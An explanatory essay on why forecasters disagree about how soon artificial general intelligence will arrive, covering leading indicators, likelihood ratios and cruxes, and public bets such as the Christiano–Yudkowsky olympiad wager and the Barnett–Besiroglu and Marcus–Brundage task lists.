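# Which observable signals could settle how hard artificial general intelligence is

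## What the disagreement is about and what a signal must do to settle it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Forecasts of its arrival run from a couple of years to many decades, even among people who have studied the question at length. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the question gave their median estimates of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy said 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI said 40. People who think AGI is likely within a few years are said to have "short timelines", and people who think it is likely decades away are said to have "long timelines".

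Forecasters who want to know sooner who is right look for leading indicators, which are observations anyone can make before AGI arrives that should differ depending on whether it is near or far. Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) finds them by comparing two scenarios. In the slowest one Newman could argue for, by 2035 AI is as embedded in daily life as the smartphone, but the overall order of things is intact. In the fastest, he still had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028. The differences he listed include reasoning skill that extends beyond mathematics and code, agents that work for hours on the open internet, adoption beyond enthusiasts, and at least one new technique a year as important as the last big one. These indicators vary so much because "how hard is AGI?" combines several questions. At least four are worth separating,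 since an indicator may bear on one but not the others.

### Four questions in one

The disagreement is about whether present methods are enough to produce AGI or whether it needs ideas that nobody has had yet. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of ...*, cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, would produce AGI. Newman also thinks AGI needs several more breakthroughs, probably including a way for models to keep learning after their training ends. He counts only one major breakthrough in the roughly two years before he wrote, "reasoning models", which work through a problem in written steps before answering. His slow scenario assumes a breakthrough like this every few years, and his fast one assumes at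 least one a year. Erdil's 2023 estimate of when AGI would arrive also depended heavily on whether present methods are enough. He gave a 50% chance that a forecasting model based on computing power captured most of what mattered, in which case he would more or less share Cotra's forecast. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected the kind of long wait that seems reasonable for a technology no one has concrete plans for building.

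A separate question is whether skill on tidy tasks carries over to messy work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and its makers favour self-contained tasks with checkable answers because those are easy to mark. Much paid work is not like that. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) discusses GDPval, a benchmark on which OpenAI and hundreds of experts tried to reproduce realistic job tasks. GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts soon after the benchmark's release, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. The article also describes a trial of AI agents on three tasks from its author's own job. One was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack. ChatGPT's agent moved the main text but made up the footnotes. That was in February 2026 and the failure may not last, but it shows that a system can match experts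 on a test and still fail at two hours of clerical work. Newman adds that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to that part's share of the whole, which engineers call Amdahl's law. An AI that does half of someone's job instantly, and none of the other half, can at most double that person's output.

Forecasters also disagree about how sharply AI progress will accelerate. AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes continuous progress that accelerates sharply. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explained the loop behind this acceleration: AI gets good enough at coding to speed up AI research, the research produces better AI, and about a year after coding is automated, the loop produces superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Erdil doubts that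 progress will accelerate this much. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave roughly a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He argued that research needs experiments and data as well as thought, so a shortage of chips would soon limit what extra researchers could do. In *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse also traces the disagreement to how far automated researchers could improve algorithms with chips and data held fixed. The answer affects how to interpret all the other evidence, because if the loop works, an AI that is very bad at most jobs may still be close to AGI, provided it is good at AI research.

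The last disagreement is about how fast capability turns into economic change. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil expected that even perfect digital copies of a productive human would take a few years, perhaps a decade, to transform the economy, because people would not start using them at once. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect barriers to adoption to set the pace, as they did for earlier general-purpose technologies. Slow adoption is therefore hard to interpret. Newman argues that it need not be evidence against AGI arriving soon, so long as the obstacles do not slow AI development itself. But he also notes that where inertia keeps firms from using AI, the reason may be that AI is still too inflexible to fit into a workplace the way a new employee does, which would be evidence against AGI arriving soon.

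Definitions of AGI implicitly answer some of these questions. Newman's threshold is AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. Erdil forecasts when remote work will be fully automated. A forecaster could give different dates for these two milestones without changing their expectations about the future.

### Agreement about benchmarks, disagreement about AGI

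Some people with long timelines expect slower progress on benchmarks, but people can also reach long timelines by trusting benchmarks less. Epoch AI made this second point in its analysis of a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025, using Lifland and Erdil as the example. At the time, Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031, and Erdil's median for the automation of remote work was about 2045. A crucial part of the difference is what each thinks a high benchmark score is evidence of.

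The "benchmarks-and-gaps" method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) reflects Lifland's reading. It first forecasts when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from the evaluation group METR. (A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them.) It then adds the time needed to get from that system to one that can handle real tasks at the best AI company. Saturating the benchmark is therefore an intermediate step, and how long the rest will take remains uncertain.

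Erdil does not think the line goes there. He wrote that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, and that "impressiveness" is no substitute because nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do most remote jobs. He preferred to extrapolate revenue, and got his estimate of 20 years by assuming that revenue growth would slow. A strong test result need not change such a view much. In his median scenario from 2023, AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years and individual AI companies would earn some $30 billion a year within ten, but AI would still be unable to replace people across most of the economy. He has revised his estimate, though. Between 2023 and April 2025, his median wait fell from 40 years to about 20, on nearly the same threshold.

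Lifland does not take scores at face value either, which is why his method has a gap in it. The same holds for his co-authors. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from 2025, they and the two "normal technology" authors agreed that AI might by 2027 or 2028 saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they do not measure the thing people take them to measure, and they expect many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 authors accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it smaller. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and work on its own at least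 as well as top humans. (Forecasts like these keep moving. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind AI 2027, brought Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.)

Members of the two camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. This makes the dispute hard to settle, because if both sides expect the same next few years, the events of those years will not show which side is right. In a similar result from the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

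### What an observation is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view of a larger question. A question can be a crux for one person and not for another. In the 2023 dialogue, the participants imagined an AI that had practised on platform and adventure games and then became decent at a first-person shooter within an hour of first seeing it. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would shorten his timelines substantially, and Cotra's would have shortened too. It was not a crux for Kokotajlo, who expected AI that was much worse at transferring skills to new tasks to speed up research anyway, because companies would train it directly on machine-learning engineering.

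The likelihood ratio puts a number on such reactions. It is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. To use it, write a probability as odds (70% is 7 to 3) and apply Bayes' rule:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance and another gives it 10%. A signal four times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far would raise the first forecaster's odds from 7/3 to 28/3, a probability of about 90%, and the second's from 1/9 to 4/9, about 31%. A milestone with a probability of 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.7 if it is far has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so reaching it would move the forecasters to just 75% and 12.5%. Failing to reach it by its date would be more informative. That failure has a probability of 0.1 if AGI is near and 0.3 if it is far, so the odds would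 fall to a third of their original values, and the forecasters would drop to about 44% and 4%. Benchmark saturation looks like this kind of signal for anyone who expects it whether AGI is near or far.

In each case, both forecasters moved in the same direction. The first one's odds were 21 times the second's at the start and remained so after the strong signal, the weak one and the missing one, because each case multiplied both forecasters' odds by the same factor. The gap in log odds therefore stayed the same too. Measured in percentage points, the weak signal slightly widened the gap, from 60 points to 62.5.

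One way to settle the disagreement is with overwhelming evidence. Five independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of four, multiply the odds by 1,024 and leave the forecasters at 99.96% and 99.1%, a difference too small to matter in practice. This calculation depends on the signals being independent. Five mathematics benchmarks solved by the same new training method are closer to one signal than to five.

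The gap can also close because the two people assign different likelihood ratios to the observation. Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario, and each participant said how probable they would consider AGI by 2027 as each stage came true.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A larger model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
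| 2. A popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model, decent at some games on first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Claims that AI roughly doubles researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does basically all the research at its parent company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For Kokotajlo and Erdil, stage 5 is the signal that could do nearly all of the settling. Everyone's probability rises through the first four stages, but these two move further apart when disagreement is measured by the ratio of their odds. Kokotajlo's odds grow ninefold and Erdil's a little under sevenfold, so the ratio widens from about 16 to 21. Stage 5 then multiplies Erdil's odds by 44 and Kokotajlo's by about 2, which brings both to 95%.

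The disagreement is also partly about what one phrase means. Erdil explained that he had read stage 5 as AI doing basically all the work of running an AI lab, which he could hardly imagine without AGI. If the AI had automated only the research, he said, he might move up a little or not at all. Resolution criteria are meant to prevent this kind of ambiguity. They are written rules that decide how a forecasting question is settled, by whom, when and from what source. The dialogue's scenario had none, and one participant remarked that it would be tricky to decide whether the stages had happened. Formal questions can also fail. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people, but the question went unresolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

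If two people give different probabilities for a signal in advance, its arrival also tests their judgement. Suppose one gives an event an 80% chance by a certain date, the other gives it 20%, and it happens. An onlooker who had trusted them equally now has reason to favour the first by four to one, at least on similar questions, and the second has reason to ask which of their assumptions was wrong. How much the result bears on AGI depends on what the event measures, so Erdil could be wrong about a benchmark and reasonably keep most of his timeline. The test only works for people who can find a near-term event to disagree about, as the two parties to a bet on the mathematics olympiad did in 2021.

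## A bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2021 to 2025

The olympiad bet was between Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both work on the dangers of advanced AI, and they disagreed about whether it would arrive smoothly or abruptly. Christiano expected smooth progress because a valuable technology attracts many people, and a crowded field tends to improve in steady steps. Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence starts working only once enough pieces are in place, so an AI could be commercially unimpressive until shortly before it became overwhelmingly capable. He pointed to human evolution. For most of their history humans could not outrun a cheetah, and by the time they could build something faster they already dominated the planet.

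### The search for a disagreement

In the autumn of 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn this dispute into forecasts, which proved surprisingly hard. Christiano offered a median guess on almost any AI question put to him. Yudkowsky held that a trend might continue or break, and that usually nobody can tell which. He doubted he could find any event in the next five years that he thought 75% likely and Christiano thought 25% likely. That left only events that both men thought improbable, but that Yudkowsky thought more likely than Christiano did.

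While Yudkowsky and Christiano were talking, a possible test came up: EfficientZero, a new system that learned Atari games from far less play than earlier ones. Yudkowsky's first reaction was that it might falsify Christiano's view outright. Then an outside estimate put the gain at about fourfold, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was ordinary for two years of progress. He conceded a point to Christiano but added that most weeks look uneventful even if progress is jerky, so Christiano would collect small wins most of the time and Yudkowsky would win them back once every year or two.

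Yudkowsky also named events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a $10 trillion training run, and a world economy that doubles within four years before AI ends the world. Christiano did not expect the first, and expected the second only after the dangerous period had passed. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but could not find terms that paid out much before the end of the world. He had also looked for a clear disagreement among claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found none.

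Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a question about mathematics to bet on. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students, who get four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. The IMO Grand Challenge was a standing goal to build an AI that could win gold, and Christiano's first reaction was that this was well over five years away. He gave it about a 1% chance by 2024, and then less than 4% by the end of 2025. The forecast on Metaculus was about 8%, and Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%".

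Christiano then read the papers from the ten olympiads between 2011 and 2020. He judged that a machine winning gold was unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in four, and imaginable in two. He had underestimated how often solving four problems is enough for gold, and a machine would get a new attempt every year. He therefore raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for the harder feat of solving the hardest problem on the paper. The increase came from learning more about the exam, as no AI system had improved in the meantime.

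### The terms and the promised updates

In February 2022, Christiano published the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They staked only their reputations on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold under the contest's time limits at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, which a written rule usually identified as number six. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

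Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his views. It would be evidence that powerful AI was closer, and that the pace of progress would depend more on engineering effort and social factors than on gradual scaling. His probability of "transformative AI" (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from modest to overwhelming capability, might rise from 30% to 50%. These updates imply likelihood ratios, as described in the previous section, of about 2 and 2.3.

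They also imply what he should have concluded from four years without a gold. A forecaster's present probability must equal the average of its possible later values, weighted by how likely each is. With an 8% chance of gold, the figures are as follows.

| Christiano's belief | In 2022 | After a gold (his figure) | After no gold (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |
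| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

Four years of failure would have changed his estimate by less than two percentage points, so he could learn much from the bet only if he lost it.

### One bit of credit

Christiano promised Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a win. To count the bits, divide the winner's probability for what happened by the loser's and take the logarithm to base 2:

- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = log₂(2) = 1 bit.
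- If none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = log₂(1.095) ≈ 0.13 bits.

Yudkowsky stood to gain nearly eight times as much as Christiano because he was backing the less likely outcome. Each man expected a small gain by his own probabilities, from a bet that could take up to four years to settle. Christiano's expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits, and Yudkowsky's was about 0.05 bits.

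Christiano said he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets. In the 2021 exchange, he had calculated how far one might shift the odds between his view and Yudkowsky's. Suppose he gives each of eight independent events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none happens, the odds move in Christiano's favour by a factor of (0.96 / 0.88)⁸, or about 2. If exactly one happens, they move in Yudkowsky's favour by a factor of 3 × (0.88 / 0.96)⁷, or about 1.6. Eight such bets could therefore shift the odds in either direction, while the olympiad bet could shift them by roughly as much only in Yudkowsky's favour.

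Christiano first wrote that someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight after a gold medal. A commenter replied that a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, given how little work either man had put into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

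MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) presented the bet as reflecting Christiano and Yudkowsky's different views on how continuous and predictable AI progress is. Christiano thought a gold medal would reveal little about continuity, because his claim was about crowded fields and theorem-proving had attracted little investment. Theorem-proving also had almost no trend, so the bet could not test his habit of extrapolating trends. Because it has little economic value, the bet could not test his expectation that money would pour into valuable uses of AI well before AI transformed the world. The bet also had little bearing on the nature of intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. He wrote that other questions did bear on these matters, but that the two had not found one they disagreed about.

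### Five problems out of six

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems solved four of that year's six problems, a silver-medal score. Christiano had said in advance that a silver would not change his view or count in Yudkowsky's favour. He had guessed a 20% chance of a bronze or silver.

The 2025 contest took place on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems but not the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. According to the announcement, reproduced in the discussion thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked within the contest's time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded them. Two days later Google announced the same score for its model, which also failed to solve problem six. The olympiad's own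 coordinators had marked the Google model's proofs.

Christiano confirmed that he had lost. The outcome fit his 4% forecast about the hardest problem, but he got no credit against Yudkowsky for it because Yudkowsky had never given a probability.

The result surprised people closer to the work than either bettor. The price on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money Manifold market that traders had set up based on the bet, had been about 85% earlier in the year and had fallen to around 40% just before the announcement. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined the company, he thought a gold in 2025 was really unlikely.

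### What the wording left open

The bet resolved without a dispute, though its wording could easily have caused one. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle", because a company might have a capable model and not release it, and Christiano did not care about the requirement either. Dropping it decided the outcome, since neither winning model was public. A related Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, excluded unreleased models. Another market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, had about $1 million in trades and used the Grand Challenge and a separate mathematics prize as its resolution sources. Late trades on that market priced "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar.

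The deadline was a worse problem because Yudkowsky and Christiano had described it differently. Yudkowsky had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which he thought a company might show on past problems held back from training. Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the olympiad it took. Traders commenting on the Manifold market argued over whether a model released in early 2025 could win the bet by solving the 2024 paper. One thought it should count if the model had never seen the problems. Another replied that a model built after an olympiad plainly failed the "built before" condition. Christiano said he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

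Before that contest, he explained how he interpreted the terms. He would have said 10% instead of 8% if they had allowed attempts on the 2025 paper until the end of December, and far more if they had allowed any past olympiad at any time. He also ruled out partial credit, changes to the system after its makers had seen the problems, and running a hundred systems in order to report the best. These rules addressed an objection that the mathematician Terence Tao later raised, in July. Tao pointed out that a team of students who would otherwise miss bronze could reliably win gold if their leader gave them days per problem, let them confer, submitted only their best answers, or quietly withdrew the team when they failed. Tao declined to comment on results from any company that had not disclosed its method beforehand.

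### Whether the medal was news

Three weeks after the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals provided little information about new capabilities because of an unlucky mix of problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is very easy and 50 is "brutal". An olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Chen rated the five that the models solved at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth at 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or lower.

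AI had already passed that level. In May 2025 Google reported that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and a year earlier DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. Even the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 when given four attempts. The five successes were therefore within the range AI was already known to handle. The failure on problem six ruled out only extremely rapid progress, because no system had solved anything close to that hard. A problem rated 35 or 40 that required some creativity would have been far more informative.

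The proofs support the same conclusion. The hardest of the five problems, in number theory, can be solved by trying the obvious substitutions, which the models did. The easiest depends on noticing that one line must lie along a side of a triangle, which lets a larger case be reduced to a smaller one. Chen's solution makes that step in a sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributed to weak spatial intuition.

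Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* distinguished results that would generate hype from results that would be informative. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, with nearly all of that probability coming from the case where the contest had at most one hard combinatorics problem, and said that a win in that case should not change expectations much. The contest did have at most one such problem, but a different kind of system won gold.

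AlphaProof is a specialized system that writes proofs in a formal language a computer can check. OpenAI said that its medal-winning model was a general language model, improved through general-purpose reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computation while answering. Reinforcement learning works most easily where a computer can mark the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. A proof in ordinary language runs to pages, and an expert has to mark it. If OpenAI had found a way to train models on work like that, the method might carry over to law or research, which would matter much more than a medal. Greg Burnham, who wrote the Epoch AI pieces, said he had not expected language models to get this good at proofs so soon.

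A sceptic in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* was not persuaded, arguing that training might have found a shortcut that works only for tasks whose answers can be checked in principle. Proofs can be, since anyone can translate them into a formal language, and OpenAI had not said whether it trained the model on them. The olympiad did not test the hard-to-verify work that the sceptic cared about, which was acting competently in the real world.

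The general method seems more important than the score for judging whether present methods can lead to AGI, but the olympiad score was poor evidence that the method was general. The company Harmonic, whose system writes formal proofs as AlphaProof does, solved the same five problems, so the results could not distinguish a specialist system from a general one. Observers had to trust OpenAI's description or wait to see the method work elsewhere, and OpenAI said it would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months. Epoch AI thought the contest did show that the models were reliable. They had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, even though no program could check the proofs and only experts could agree on whether they were valid. That skill would be useful well outside mathematics.

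Yudkowsky expected abrupt change and won his bet, but Epoch AI's analysis suggests that the event he bet on arrived in fairly small steps. It described models in March 2025 that had much of what they needed to solve national-olympiad problems, a clear success on one such problem in May, and a modest further gain in July. Noam Brown of OpenAI gave some evidence for abrupt change, saying that a small team had pursued an idea few believed in and that the result surprised many of the company's own researchers. Because the bet was on a date, its outcome does not show whether progress was abrupt or just much faster than expected.

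### What the two men said later

Christiano's fullest comments on his error date from just before the 2025 contest, when he still might have won the bet. He attributed his extreme early numbers to overestimating how hard tasks in his own domain are, and to Yudkowsky having picked the forecast he most disagreed with. He thought a wish to stay consistent had probably kept his final figure too low as well. But he thought the main cause was that public progress in mathematics over the four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. His main worry had been that a conventional theorem-prover would get lucky in an easy year, and he had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard combinatorics. The 2025 contest did turn out to be easy, but it was a language model that won, and it did so without doing any hard combinatorics.

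When a trader on the Manifold market asked Yudkowsky how he would rule, he said he expected that he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled, and hoped they would write it up. They don't seem to have published a joint account. After the resolution, one reader of the original post said they had lost track of what the disagreement was about.

Christiano's forecasts have since gone far beyond the promised 40% by 2040. In November 2026, by then a member of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). That is a higher bar than transformative AI and a much nearer date. In a lecture that month, he attributed his alarm to the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months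 rather than to the olympiad, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

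## Wagers between optimists and sceptics on lists of tasks

The olympiad bet depended on one exam, which happened to be easy. A bet on a list of tasks is less subject to such luck, but what it shows depends on how many tasks AI has to complete. If two out of seven are enough, the optimist can win once AI completes the two easiest, even if the other five are impossible. If AI must complete eight out of ten, it can fail only the two hardest, so the result depends on the third-hardest.

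### Two milestones out of seven

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), called this strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would happen. Takers could bet at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or stake $3 to win $1 with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Barnett later reviewed each milestone and found fault with nearly all of them.

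| Milestone | Threshold | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Over 80% in every subject | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A very large training run | Over 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion of rented computing, for one model | The existing growth trend would get there |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Over 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
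| APPS, a set of programming problems | Over 80% of the competition-level ones at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold medal | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that does the dishes and puts them away | Error rate under 1%, in less than 120% of the human time | Probably still a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

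Some readers replied that the offer did not contradict the post. Someone taking the bet would expect to profit only if they gave two milestones more than a 50% chance by 2026, or more than 75% by 2030, and the post had given only a 30% chance, to a different claim. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be imminent should consider two of them much more likely than that. Others pointed out that people who expect a catastrophe have little use for winnings that arrive after it.

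Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the second bet, but at those odds it was worth making if he had more than a 25% chance of winning.

The two-of-seven rule was harder on the sceptics than it looks. Suppose each milestone has a 25% chance, independent of the others. The chance that at least two happen is

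1 − 0.75⁷ − 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.56

so a sceptic who thought every milestone unlikely should still expect to lose. If all seven were certain to happen together or not at all, the chance would be just 25%, but then the list would be no better than a single event. The real list was somewhere in between. Four of its milestones test how well a model reasons in text or code, so one good language model could pass several.

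### An early concession

In June 2022 Google's Minerva, a language model specialised in mathematics, scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many needed only routine calculation. The old record also came from a version of GPT-2, a small and dated model, so it understated what models could already do. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. But he mainly concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics, and he brought his median date for AGI forward by only a few years. Someone on the other side of the bet thought this excused his error too easily, because models that existed when he offered the bet already had the skill and it had gone unnoticed. They proposed a second bet that replaced MATH with a better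 item, and Barnett declined.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December. When Barnett conceded, AI had not clearly reached any of the milestones. GPT-4, released that week, averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet's terms required 80% in every subject. Barnett thought that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality.

Later events supported him. The olympiad gold came in July 2025, within the earlier deadline, and three years after the offer one reader judged that the benchmark and mathematics milestones had been met but the two physical ones had not. Even so, a bet left to run could have ended in an argument, because the terms excluded any model that had seen the test questions in training. In 2024 a commenter cited evidence that some models had seen the MATH problems, though others thought the evidence weak.

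Barnett revised his view of AGI as well as his view of the test, though mostly for reasons unrelated to the list. In *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), he gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% in a year, or something equally significant. He thought the mid-2030s were the most likely time. His earlier median on a similar definition had been around 2070. Using ChatGPT had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were not a strong barrier for language models. He had also underestimated how fast companies might raise their training budgets, and he now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. When a commenter argued that losing the bet should bring his date forward to the late 2020s, he replied that it depended on the meaning of AGI. For AI that does very well in college exams, his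 median had moved from about 2030 to 2025.

Besiroglu and Barnett have since made bolder forecasts. According to Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 per paper. Barnett expected the AI 2027 scenario to look roughly correct until about 2029, but he did not expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year through then.

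### Marcus's five tasks, then ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, has tried to bet on lists that come closer to general intelligence. When Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet at even stakes in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022). Musk would win if AI could do three of five things in 2029: explain what is happening in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus compiled the list with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In 2024 he added that a single system had to do the three tasks.

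Other people raised the pool to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, 2022), but Musk did not reply. In April 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* (2024), Marcus offered to bet $1 million against that prediction and listed more tasks that he thought were out of reach. Musk did not reply to that offer either.

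Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did bet with Marcus. On 30 December 2024, the two agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on ten tasks from Marcus's earlier lists, leaving out cooking and other physical work. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. A panel of judges will decide the result. Nearly every task has a part that anyone could check and a part that only a judge could settle.

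| Task | What anyone could check | What the judges must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Invented events, spoilers | Whether the system grasps motives and knows when to laugh |
| Read a new novel | Mistakes about the plot | Whether its answers go beyond the literal text |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Unsupported facts | Whether they match those in the *New York Times* |
| Learn almost any new video game | Hours taken | Whether it has mastered the basics and can solve original puzzles |
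| Write legal briefs | Invented cases | Whether they are cogent and persuasive |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Length, failures | How much of it is borrowed from libraries |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Very little | Quality, and how much people helped |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Very little | Quality, and how much people helped |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Whether the result holds | Whether it shifts a paradigm, and how much people helped |
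| Formalise published proofs | Whether 20 out of 20 pass a proof checker | Whether the formal statements match the originals |

The Barnett–Besiroglu terms relied on published results, so a milestone could stay unmet just because nobody had reported on it. Tesla, for example, would have had to publish its own error rate. Marcus and Brundage's bet is about what is feasible, so their judges may count a task that nobody has tried if it looks achievable with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

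Eight out of ten is a demanding rule. Brundage can afford to miss only two tasks, so AI must manage at least one of the three that call for prize-winning books, screenplays or discoveries. One reader remarked that these were closer to superintelligence than to AGI and that Marcus had got a good deal. At face value, odds of ten to one make sense for Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91%. If the tasks were independent, he would need to give each of them about 89%, and at 70% each he would have only a 38% chance of winning. (The money is a loose guide to his confidence, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins.)

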